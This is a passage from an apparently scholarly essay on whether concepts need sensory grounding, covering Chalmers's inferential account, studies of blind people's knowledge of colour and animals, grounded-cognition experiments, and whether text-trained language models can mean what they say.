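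Nobody could read a complete description of a world, let alone of every possible one, so Chalmers looks for simpler inferences that could serve the same purpose. Some never fail, such as the inference from "Ben knows it's three" to "it's three". Others can be overridden, such as the inference from justified true belief to knowledge, which normally holds but fails if the person is right only by luck. The content of "knowledge" is whatever makes the unfailing inferences lead from truth to truth in every possible case, and makes the others do so as often as possible. The inferences may also use concepts that aren't basic, if they are lower in a fixed order than the concept being explained. "Forest" can depend on "tree" and "tree" on "plant", but then "plant" can't depend on "forest". If several contents fit the inferences equally well, Chalmers accepts that the concept is indeterminate.

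This is a good answer to the permutation argument, as long as the first tier is secure. If concepts of space belong to the first tier, what "sits on" applies to is fixed, which rules out swapping the oak and the boulder. Inferences then extend this result to "tree". The theory doesn't need to connect every word directly with the world, because it can also use inferential relations, which hyperinferentialists wrongly thought were enough on their own.

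Chalmers gives a similar answer to Kripke's problem about "plus". We can define addition using the successor of a number, the next number after it. Adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding the successor of b to a gives the successor of a + b. To work out 57 + 65, we start with 57 and take the successor 65 times, which gives 122. The rival function that gives 5 doesn't fit this definition, even if Ana has never done this sum or tends to get it wrong.

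But Kripke could ask the same question about "successor". Ana has counted only so far, and her counting also fits a function that agrees with the successor function up to some enormous number and then differs. Chalmers expects the concepts in the first tier to fix a relation that goes on forever, but he doesn't explain how they do it. We don't yet have a solution, but his definition makes some progress by reducing the problem about "plus" to one about "successor", so that one solution would serve for all of arithmetic.

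### The circle that Chalmers admits

Not every inference can help to fix a concept's content. People who think bachelors are untidy should have the same concept of a bachelor as people who don't. Chalmers wants to count only a priori inferences, which people can justify without evidence about the world. The inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" qualifies, but the inference to "untidy" doesn't. He rejects Quine's arguments against distinguishing a priori inferences from others.

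Chalmers acknowledges a more serious difficulty. The inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" seems to be a priori because of what "bachelor" means. If so, we can't explain what the word means by saying which inferences are a priori. He thinks a version of this problem also faces theories like Brandom's, because what people ought to infer from a claim seems to depend on what the claim says. He doesn't think this refutes Brandom, but he tries to avoid the problem by appealing to facts about what people are disposed to do.

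Chalmers looks for a psychological mark of the right inferences that we can recognise without knowing what the concepts mean. The mark might be that people find these inferences compelling without relying on any further premise, that they are never willing to give them up, or that the inferences have a distinctive feel. None works perfectly. Many people find the gambler's fallacy just as compelling, and some never give it up. If it counted as one of the right inferences, it would help to fix the meaning of "likely", and we would have to look for a meaning that made the fallacy correct. Chalmers concedes that such marks are only rough guides to what is a priori, and he is "far from entirely confident" that the project can succeed.

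He also concedes that his account might explain why a thinker's concept is about trees and not boulders, but doesn't explain how anything comes to be a thinker with judgments in the first place. This matters for Harnad's question because the account uses the notions of judgment and inference, and a judgment is already about something. His claims also apply only to people who have mastered a concept. Ben, who can't tell a beech from an elm, gets the referent of "beech" by inferring that something is a beech if people in his community call it one.

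### Whether the basic concepts must come from the senses

Chalmers doesn't have a final list of basic concepts. These are his main candidates, with his tentative division into concepts that depend on direct awareness of something and concepts that have to do with structure:

| Group | Examples | Probable source of content |
|---|---|---|
| Colours and similar qualities | red | Direct awareness |
| Consciousness | conscious | Direct awareness |
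| Space and time | space, time | Perhaps direct awareness |
| The speaker's own position | I, now, this | Direct awareness |
| Logic | not, there exists | Structure |
| Mathematics | number, successor | Structure |
| Laws and causes | law | Structure |
| What depends on what | in virtue of | Structure |
| Value | ought, good | Perhaps structure |

"Tree" and "horse" aren't on the list. Harnad would teach a child those words by showing her examples, while Chalmers would build them from simpler concepts. Chalmers is asking which concepts the content of the others depends on. He isn't describing the order in which people learn words, since a child certainly learns "tree" before "in virtue of".

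Following Russell, Chalmers calls this kind of direct awareness acquaintance. The concept of red gets its content from experiences of red, and a person applies it by taking such an experience at face value. One could explain the content of the experience by its biological function, as Neander does. Chalmers doubts that this would succeed, for the same reasons he doubts that physical science can explain consciousness, and he is prepared to treat acquaintance as basic. Acquaintance is close to the awareness of sense data that Sellars attacked as a myth. Treating it as basic also means that Chalmers's theory explains how most concepts get their content only by relying on an unexplained relation for some of the others.

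The list shows that the senses can't supply the whole base. Harnad's definition of "zebra" needs "and" as well as "horse" and "stripes", and no feature detector responds to "and". The dictionary studies left such words out. The rules of inference already explain what "and" means, so this isn't a serious problem. "And" has no referent for a permutation to swap. Chalmers, too, suggests that logical concepts may get their content from their distinctive inferential roles, without depending on lower concepts.

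Causal concepts are more difficult. "Cause" has an inferential role too. If the frost caused the pipe to burst, then there was a frost, the pipe burst, and the bursting didn't cause the frost. But "cause" also refers to a relation between events, and by Newman's argument many relations would fit those inferences. If its inferential role alone gave "cause" its content, the word could refer to any of them. Chalmers takes seriously the possibility that people are acquainted with causation in experience, perhaps when Ana leans on a door and feels it give way. If they aren't, he needs something like Lewis's natural relations to pick out the right one.

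So the base can't consist only of logic and mathematics. If it did, everything we said about the world would be a claim about its structure, and Newman showed how little such claims tell us. Harnad is right that some basic concepts have to refer to things in a way that doesn't depend on inference, but the argument doesn't require these concepts to come from any particular sense or to be about how things look or feel. People can learn about space by touch as well as by sight, and about causes by acting on things. Of the groups on Chalmers's list, only colours and similar qualities seem to depend on one particular sense.

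## What can be known about the perceptible world from words alone

If basic concepts don't have to come from any particular sense, a person who lacks a sense could still have most of them. Philosophers have asked what a thinker with no senses could think about, and psychologists have studied people who have never seen. Language models provide a newer test, because they train on a vast amount of writing about how things look, sound and feel.

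### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that a being could think without ever having been able to sense anything. He calls such a being a pure thinker. It receives no input from outside, has no sensory experiences and can't form mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in still air with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart. Avicenna thought this man would be certain that he existed while knowing nothing of his body. The man isn't quite a pure thinker, since he could see if somebody uncovered his eyes.

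Chalmers asks us to imagine a computer with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. He says that we can conceive of this, and that what we can conceive of is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise. He then looks for such a reason. Some psychologists hold that every concept consists partly of sensory representations, but this is much more plausible for "red" than for "two". Putnam's arguments suggest that nobody can think about water without some connection to water, but it is hard to construct a Twin Earth case for "plus". Each theory Chalmers considers gives him reason to accept that some thoughts depend on the senses, the body or the surroundings, but not that all do.

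Someone who shares Harnad's worry will object to the first step. We can imagine a machine whose states change in the pattern of a proof, but Chalmers also describes those states as judgments about numbers, and the dispute is over whether they could be about anything. He has a plausible reply for arithmetic, because thinking about numbers may involve little more than reasoning in the right pattern, but the same claim about trees would be much harder to defend.

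A pure thinker could also wonder what causes its thoughts, or suppose that the world contains quantities related by certain laws. Newman's objection to Russell applies to such a theory if the thinker knows causation only by its inferential role. A pure thinker can't learn about causation by pushing a door, but it might notice one of its thoughts leading to another, and this could give it direct knowledge of one relation.

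Chalmers then adds language. A pure thinker/talker has no sight, hearing or touch, but it receives and produces text. He doesn't claim that language models are thinkers of this kind, only that such thinkers are possible. These are the limits he suggests for each:

| Concept | Pure thinker | Pure thinker/talker |
|---|---|---|
| two, and, I | Yes | Yes |
| red | Only as a position in a mathematical structure | Partly, by deferring to people who see red |
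| walking | Only in theory | Partly, by deferring to people who walk |
| space | A mathematical conception | Arguably still not the full concept |
| "that", said of an object in view | No | Only by taking over another speaker's "that" |
| Barack Obama | Only through a description | Yes, by picking up the name |
| water | Only through a description | Yes, by picking up the word |

Language helps with Obama and water because other speakers' use of the words already connects them with the man and the liquid, as the causal theory requires. It helps less with red. Chalmers compares the thinker/talker to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black and white room. She can discuss red expertly, and her word "red" refers to the colour, but she seems to learn something when she leaves the room and sees it. If Chalmers is right,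 text can be enough to refer to a colour without conveying the whole concept.

### Animals that blind people have never touched

Blind children soon learn that colour words don't refer to texture, a mistake John Locke thought a blind person could make even after learning to call marigolds yellow. In 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that physical things have colours and that people can perceive those colours only with their eyes.

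Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested knowledge of this kind in more detail. They gave twenty adults born blind and twenty sighted adults cards with animal names in Braille or print. Participants ranked some of the animals by size and by height. They sorted thirty animals into piles three times, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also picked the odd one out by shape from groups of three, and said whether each animal had skin, fur, feathers or scales.

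The researchers counted how often each group, blind and sighted, put each pair of animals in the same pile. They then calculated the correlation between the groups, which would be 1 if both ranked the pairs in the same order and 0 if their rankings were unrelated. It was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. In the ordering tasks, both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only sighted people consistently ranked bears above cows. Blind participants seemed to know the broad groups of animals well, but the differences within each group less well.

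Blind and sighted people agreed most about shape and least about colour. If the blind participants had learned all this by remembering what sighted people had told them, they should have done best on whatever is easiest to describe, which was colour. Sighted participants needed only a word or two for their colour piles, such as "white" or "black and white", and mostly chose the same words, while their descriptions of the shape piles were long and varied.

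Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. The disagreements fit this explanation:

- Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do.
- More than half said that sharks have scales. They were right, but the scales are so fine that most sighted people answered "skin".
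- Given a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, most blind participants picked out the giraffe, which is the only one that isn't a bird. Most sighted participants picked the parrot.

Colour is harder to infer, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. When blind participants sorted animals by colour, they still grouped them by biological kind to some extent, whereas sighted participants did not.

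This is somewhat encouraging for inferentialists, because people formed true beliefs about things they had never perceived from the inferential role of words like "bird". But these inferences lead to words such as "wing" and "feather", and a blind person can feel a feather. Locke similarly explained why shapes should be easier than colours. Blind people know shapes by touch, so they can understand a description of a round thing as well as anyone, but they can connect "white" only with other words. Kim and colleagues accept that their results can't exclude this explanation.

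Another possibility is that people rarely say what colour familiar animals are. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, a published reply to the study, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that such language is a poor guide to the typical colours of animals. People have little reason to mention that a polar bear is white, since most listeners already know it. So even if colours are easy to put into words, they may be hard to learn from what people talk about.

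### Colours and the reasons for them

In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that people born blind understood as well as sighted people did that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). Yet only about half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, whereas all the sighted ones did. This is almost the reverse of what Locke's view suggests, which is that blind people could learn separate facts about colours but wouldn't understand them.

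Both groups also expected two stop signs to match in colour more often than two cars. A stop sign's colour helps drivers recognise it, while a car works as well in any colour. The two groups gave similar explanations, and made similar predictions about invented objects that nobody could have described to them. They shared an understanding of what an object's colour depends on and what it is for, although they often disagreed about which colour an object has.

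Hauptman, Keil and colleagues extended this work in 2025 in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. In each pair, many colours would help one object do its job but would be useless or distracting in the other.

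Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, and by about the same amount. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted comparison group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted participants. When asked to explain their answers, sighted people often mentioned objects they had seen. A blind participant said of fairy tale books that colours "grab a kid's attention". The researchers concluded that blind people work out how colourful a thing is from what its makers wanted it to do.

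The researchers put the same questions to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as text-only. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with each group's, and it too gave more colours to objects that benefit from them. Within the pairs, however, its answers tracked blind people's fairly well but had no reliable relation to sighted people's. It also made some odd estimates, such as one for scrapbooking tape that was far higher than anyone else's. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model reasons about makers' intentions or draws on the huge number of descriptions in its training data. The model's explanations can't settle this alone, since one of them, about instruction manuals, began "Most I've seen".

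Language also passes on associations that seem to come from sight. Sighted people associate red with heat, perhaps because they have seen embers glow. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan note that many people born blind make very similar associations (*Learning about color from language*, 2025). Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found that people who went blind early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do (*Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, 2018). Red isn't literally heavier than yellow, so a blind person could hardly have learned this from an explicit statement of fact.

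A person born blind can therefore have much of the inferential role of "red". She lacks the entry move, but Brandom could say that other members of her community make it and that she relies on their reports. Her word refers to red for the same reason that Putnam's "elm" refers to elms. None of these experiments tested whether she lacks anything else, such as what Mary learns when she leaves her room, because participants could answer every question in words or by moving cards.

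### Hands, ears and a body

Unlike the learner with only a Chinese dictionary, blind people hear dogs, smell oranges and climb trees, and they learn language from people who hand them things while naming them. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a preregistered study from 2025, blind and sighted participants silently acted out words and listed the features of what the words name. Blind people produced gestures less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but just as often for things they could handle. Given "banana", people in both groups might pretend to peel one, but sighted people were more likely to then draw its curved outline in the air.

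*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) presents evidence that touch makes up for some of what blind people miss. People who had been blind from an early age rated how strongly they associated words with each of six senses. Blind people's knowledge of shape or texture therefore can't show what a learner could get from words alone. Colour is a better test because it has no counterpart in touch or hearing. But blind people still connect "yellow" with bananas they have held and "red" with heat they have felt, so their knowledge of colour shows how much words can teach someone who already has a good deal of contact with the world.

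### Concepts and the brain's sensory systems

Even if sight contributes only part of what people know about animals, thinking may still always draw on at least one of the senses. Lawrence Barsalou proposed in 1999 that concepts are made from perception. On his account, when Ana looks at a tree, her attention selects parts of the experience, such as the tree's outline or the colour of its leaves, and her memory stores traces of the brain activity involved. Traces from many trees, together with the feel of bark and the movements of climbing, form what Barsalou called a simulator. When she later thinks about trees, her brain partly recreates that activity.

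*Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (2025) explains that research on grounded cognition began in opposition to the view that concepts are amodal symbols, which work like words in a language of thought and aren't tied to any of the senses. Harnad kept the symbols but used the senses to connect them to things. Barsalou goes further and replaces them with reactivated perception.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from brain scans. In 2004, Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller scanned people while they silently read words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". Words for actions of the face, arm and leg activated areas in or near the parts of the motor system that control the tongue, fingers and feet, respectively.

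Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak had reported a related effect on behaviour in 2002, which they called the action-sentence compatibility effect. Participants judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand toward or away from the body to press a button. "Open the drawer" describes a movement toward the body, and people seemed to answer faster when they had to move their hand the same way and more slowly when they had to move it the other way. It was as if understanding the sentence had already begun to prepare the movement it described.

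This effect did not replicate when eighteen laboratories tested one version of it in a preregistered study, published in 2022, in which Glenberg and Kaschak took part. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. The result doesn't bear on the brain scans, and other versions of the task might still produce the effect. But the effect had been leading evidence that preparing an action is part of understanding a sentence about it, and that claim now needs other support.

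The scans alone don't provide this support, because they show that motor areas become active but not what that activity contributes to understanding. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008 that people might understand "kick" through an amodal concept before activity spreads to the motor system. Similarly, Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell, but nobody thinks they recognised the bell by salivating.

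To decide between these accounts, researchers have to change the sensory or motor activity and see whether understanding changes too. Pulvermüller and colleagues did this in 2005 by applying magnetic pulses to the brain's motor areas. After a pulse to the arm area, people recognised arm words faster than leg words, and a pulse to the leg area had the opposite effect. Motor areas can therefore influence how people process words. But participants only had to tell real words from meaningless strings, so a change in speed doesn't show that the meaning of "kick" consists of motor activity.

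*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (2021) treats blindness from birth as another test. People born blind have never seen what words describe, yet they talk much as sighted people do. According to *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025), parts of their brains outside the visual system also specialise in living things. But they judge the similarity of particular birds, such as crows and doves, differently from sighted people, and differ less about places such as swamps and bays. So seeing animals can't be necessary for having concepts of them, though it seems to affect the details. Barsalou could reply that blind people simulate what they have heard and felt, which is reasonable for "dog" but less convincing for "flamingo".

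Chalmers reports a current consensus that thinking uses both sensory and amodal representations, and that the evidence favours amodal ones for abstract subjects such as mathematics. This view is more moderate than Barsalou's original claim, and it concerns only the format in which human brains store concepts. Even if Ana always pictured a tree when she thought about trees, something would still have to make that picture a picture of trees, as the treeless planet example showed.

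### How language models rate words

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate, for each sense and each part of the body, how strongly they experience what a word names. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini for the same ratings of about 4,400 words. The GPT models, tested in 2023, at first responded that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly human beings experience each thing.

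The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Seven don't ask about a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or how large a thing is. Six concern senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concern actions with body parts such as the hand or foot. The researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. With four models, this gave the following results:

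| Type of dimension | Comparisons | No evidence that the model agreed less well than people do |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 produced all six of the sensory and motor successes. Its ratings of pleasantness correlated at 0.93 with average human ratings, compared with 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may have been hardest either because people seldom describe it in writing or because knowledge of it depends on having a body. For the second explanation, they cite evidence that damage to the motor cortex impairs people's processing of action words. Better text would solve the problem under the first explanation but not under the second.

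Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, provide some evidence that text contains more than these scores suggest. They trained a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on human ratings of some words and tested it on 1,572 words. The correlation between the pattern of similarities among the model's ratings and the human pattern rose from 0.19 before this training to 0.72 after it. For "shouter", the original model gave fairly similar ratings on all the dimensions, while the trained one gave high ratings for hearing and for actions of the mouth, as people do.

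This training gave the model no new experience of shouting. To rate new words, it had to combine what it had from earlier training with what it had learned about how people use the scales. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its ratings of English words, and its ratings for movement improved even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less, which suggests that part of the original problem was turning what the model had learned into numbers. The new ratings came from people with bodies, so this isn't quite learning from ordinary text, but the results make it less likely that models simply lack sensory and motor knowledge.

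More recent models rate words well without such training. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.87 between two groups of people. Larger models did better, but sensory dimensions were still the weakest.

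A single rating can also hide differences between a word's meanings. People experience the "bat" that flies differently from the "bat" that hits balls, and a rater who sees only the word has to choose one or average them. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) therefore collects ratings of ambiguous words in sentences. Some of the disagreement between people and models may arise because the words were rated in isolation rather than because models lack senses.

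### What comes to mind

Chlapanis and colleagues found a much larger difference between people and models when they didn't tell the models what to rate. They repeated an experiment in which people had listed whatever properties and situations came to mind for abstract words. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. They sorted the answers into four groups: things people sense or do, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and associations between words. They then checked whether people and models gave each kind of answer for the same words.

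No model's answers had an average correlation with people's answers above 0.38, compared with an estimated correlation of about 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings less often. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models matched people no better than smaller ones. The people in this experiment answered in German and the models in English, but a second experiment with different words and categories gave almost the same result.

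So a model may be able to identify "art" as having a lot to do with emotion and still leave emotion out when someone asks what art brings to mind. It might do this because it has no feelings to report. But its later training as a helpful assistant may also contribute, since versions without that training gave answers moderately closer to people's. Someone who has felt awe might give a similar answer if they thought the question called for a definition.

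Metaphors show a similar difference. USC Chan, the occupational therapy division at the University of Southern California, describes a 2025 study in which people and ChatGPT interpreted colour metaphors. ChatGPT gave fewer explanations based on bodily experience and had more trouble with unfamiliar metaphors, such as "the meeting made him burgundy". Someone who has watched a face redden with anger can easily understand that sentence, but a reader could also work it out by knowing that burgundy is a dark red and that angry people go red. Such a task doesn't require having seen burgundy, so ChatGPT's failures are better evidence of how it used its knowledge than of what text leaves out.

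Models do well on many other questions about colour. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues studied how well models estimate which shades people associate with both concrete and abstract concepts. Models trained on text also capture much of how similar colours are to one another. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly calls aardvarks brown, but that some smaller models make mistakes such as calling bananas green, perhaps because writers mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual. A large model can learn from descriptions too rare for a blind person to hear or remember.

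### What images add

We might expect images to fill the gaps text leaves. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which they describe as trained on images as well as text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text. They measured how strongly each of their 18 dimensions is associated with sight in human ratings. The strength of this association accounted for about 70% of the variation across dimensions in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The improvement extended to touch, perhaps because people can often see how a thing would feel. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, think such comparisons can help separate what language and the senses each contribute to human concepts.

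There are several reasons to doubt that images caused the improvement. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Researchers don't agree on how to classify it, since Hauptman and colleagues treat a version from the same month as text-only. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, did about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini can process images, but its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings before Wu and colleagues trained it further. Chlapanis and colleagues also found that accepting images didn't close the gap in what models list for abstract words.

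A fairer test would compare two models that differ only in whether they trained on images. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) describes research that looks for differences between text-only models and models with perceptual input, and argues that if there are none, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters to the task. Chalmers notes that versions of GPT-4 with and without image processing got very similar scores on standard exams. He expects a powerful text model to do as well as one with images, provided it receives the same information in words.

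An image reaches a computer as a long string of numbers, which somebody could also write out as text. He sees no clear reason why only the image should give a model a concept of red if the model processes both versions in much the same way. He tentatively suggests that processing the written version might count as a kind of sensing. An image's origin may still matter to reference, because a camera records light from the tree, whereas a written description usually depends on what someone noticed and chose to say. But if a program wrote out the camera's numbers, the text would have the same origin as the image, so the format itself can't be what matters.

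Even perfect ratings wouldn't determine what a model's words refer to, since a permutation of the referents would leave every rating correct. Blind people's answers about bananas, taken alone, wouldn't determine it for their words either. But a blind person can also pick up what she thinks is a banana and discover that it is a courgette when she tries to peel it.

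## Whether text-trained language models mean what they say

A language model trained only on text has never interacted with physical objects. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that such a model can't learn what words mean, however much text it trains on. They used "form" for any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and held that meaning relates form to something outside language. Their argument is best known through a story about an octopus.

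### The octopus and the bear

In Bender and Koller's story, A and B each live alone on an island and talk to each other by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus finds the undersea cable and listens in. It knows no English, but it is good at detecting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply. It then cuts the cable and begins to answer A in B's place. This works until a bear attacks A, who asks how to fight it off with a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would have no useful answer, because it had never connected the word "stick" with any sticks. When they put a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied with nonsense.

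The argument behind the story has three premises:

- Meaning relates expressions to something outside language, such as objects or what a speaker intends to communicate.
- The octopus, like a language model in training, receives only expressions.
- Nobody can learn a relation by observing only one of the things it relates.

If these claims are all true, the octopus can't learn what the islanders' words mean. The prediction about the bear adds the claim that ignorance of meaning will eventually show in what a system says.

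Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, rejects this further claim, arguing that knowing what sticks are doesn't make anyone good at fighting bears. Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson had pointed out that most people would be no help to A, and nobody concludes that most people don't understand English. Gubelmann adds two more islanders, C and D, who are experts at fending off bears and talk about nothing else. If the octopus listened to them for long enough, it could pass on excellent advice, so it needs text on another subject rather than another kind of input, such as contact with sticks.

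Gubelmann was right about this. Current models have trained on plenty of advice about bears and can adapt it for someone who has only sticks. But none of the three premises is about performance, so they could all be true even though the prediction was false. In Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, the man also gives perfect answers without understanding Chinese.

The octopus would still have one practical limitation. It can tell A to hold the longest stick out in front, but if the stick fell into the sea and sank, the octopus wouldn't recognise it as one of the things they had been discussing. It could see and feel the stick, but nothing connects what it sees and feels with the signals in the cable. It might try to match the two, as programs have matched English words with Spanish ones. But those programs failed when the texts covered different subjects, and the islanders say little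 about the seabed, where the octopus lives. So the octopus can make inferences with "stick" but has no entry or exit moves for it. Bender and Koller's first premise implies that it doesn't know what the word means, and their critics deny that premise.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) make one such criticism in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, pointing out that many meaningful expressions have no referent. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", though there are none, and "perpetual motion machine", though there couldn't be any.

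Piantadosi and Hill's best example is "postage stamp". Stamps are usually small pieces of paper, but a country could make them of glass or sell them entirely online, and intelligent ants might use a scent. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, but people would count them as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards appeared, everyone could see at once that they might buy stamps with them. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which they call its conceptual role. They treat reference as an optional part of that role, important for some concepts and not for others.

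These examples show that an expression can have meaning without a referent of its own, but they don't show that a whole language could. "Aphid-sized accordion" is meaningful because "aphid" and "accordion" are, and there are aphids and accordions. Piantadosi and Hill also say that the right relations among concepts let a person determine what a concept refers to. This is plausible for "stamp" if "letter" and "pay" already refer to something, but the permutation argument rules it out for all words at once.

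Inferentialists have a better reply to Bender and Koller's third premise. People used their concepts when they wrote the texts, so the texts carry traces of those concepts' roles. Similarly, one can build a theory of gravity by measuring the movements it produces in the moon. Learners can sometimes recover a great deal from partial data. In 1980, Norman Packard and colleagues showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions from measurements of one. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained without zinc ions, yet it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs.

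If meaning is conceptual role, we can't tell whether a model has it just by knowing that the model trained on text. Piantadosi and Hill say that we have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. They cite several findings:

- The lists of numbers that models assign to words reflect scales such as small to big and safe to dangerous.
- After a few examples that link words to what they stand for, a model can work out how others fit.
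- Language models' states are among the best predictors of activity in people's brains as they process language.

Most of this evidence concerns similarity, which is symmetric, while inference often runs in only one direction. "It is an oak" supports "it is a tree", but not the other way round. An experiment like the one on Othello-GPT would be more convincing. Researchers could give a model text that calls something an oak, then alter the model's internal state as if the text had said "lamp post". If the model stopped concluding that the thing had roots but still concluded that it could block a path, the state would have the right sort of inferential role. Piantadosi and Hill also rely on models' success at tasks such as answering questions and continuing stories. This is weaker evidence by their own standard, since they hold that only the relations among internal states can settle the matter.

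### Which inferences text can reveal

William Merrill and colleagues have studied how much a learner could work out about these relations from text alone. They began with programming languages, because Bender and Koller had also argued that nobody could learn what programs do by reading code alone. But programmers often include tests in their code, such as a line asserting that x equals 3, and these assertions are usually true. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) imagine a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value at a given place in a program, and always gets the right answer.

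In arithmetic, an expression such as "2+6" has the same value wherever it occurs. They prove that, for any language like this, the learner can find out which expressions are equal:

- List all possible expressions in a fixed order, with the shortest first.
- Ask whether each one in turn equals "2+6", and stop at the first that does, which is "8".
- Use the position of "8" in the list to represent "2+6".

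The learner gives "5+3" the same representation, because it also leads to "8". But the method never reveals what the value is, because every answer would stay the same if we permuted the numbers that the expressions stand for. The researchers accept that if meaning is a link to objects, a system without grounding doesn't have it. They ask whether such a system could emulate meaning by preserving relations such as equality.

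They also prove that emulation can be impossible if an expression's value depends on its context. In their example, a program reports whether a number is below a secret limit, which may be infinite. The learner has to work out which numbers make the report "true". If it has asked about every number up to a million and the report was always "true", the limit could still be 1,000,001 or infinite. No finite series of questions can rule out every finite limit.

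This proof doesn't show that contact with the world would help, because someone who ran the program would get the same results as the learner who asked questions. The difficulty is closer to Kripke's problem about "plus", in which two functions agree on every sum anyone has done. The proof also requires the learner to be right about infinitely many numbers. If only the numbers up to a million mattered, the learner could find the limit with about twenty questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues suspect that natural language would be harder than code, partly because words such as "that" can depend on things outside the text, but they don't prove this.

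Ordinary text contains few explicit tests, but what people choose to say also gives clues. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, asked when these clues are enough to show that one sentence entails another, meaning that the second is true in every situation where the first is. They started with speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe.

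Suppose such speakers describe equal numbers of oaks, birches and lamp posts, and know only the sentences "it is an oak", "it is a tree" and "it is a lamp post". Someone describing an oak says "it is an oak" half the time and "it is a tree" the other half. Someone describing a birch can only say "it is a tree". So after "it is an oak", the next sentence is equally likely to be "it is an oak" or "it is a tree". After "it is a tree", the next sentence is "it is a tree" five times in six and "it is an oak" once in six. The researchers prove that, in general, one sentence entails another exactly when a speaker who has said the first is as likely to say the second as to repeat the first. A reader who knew the probabilities could therefore work out that oaks are trees without having seen either.

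Real speakers try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed. For speakers who always follow these principles, entailment shows up as redundancy. Someone who has heard "it is an oak" learns nothing more from "it is a tree", just as she would learn nothing from hearing "it is a tree" twice. The researchers prove that, for these speakers, x entails y exactly when:

P(x, then y) / P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) / P(y, then stop)

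The amount of text needed is a serious obstacle. They estimate that testing entailments between four-word sentences just by counting would take about ten billion sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Ten-word sentences would take ten million times as many. A model can estimate the probability of sentences that weren't in its training text, but the formula also requires the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. People do this so rarely that training does little to make a model's estimate accurate.

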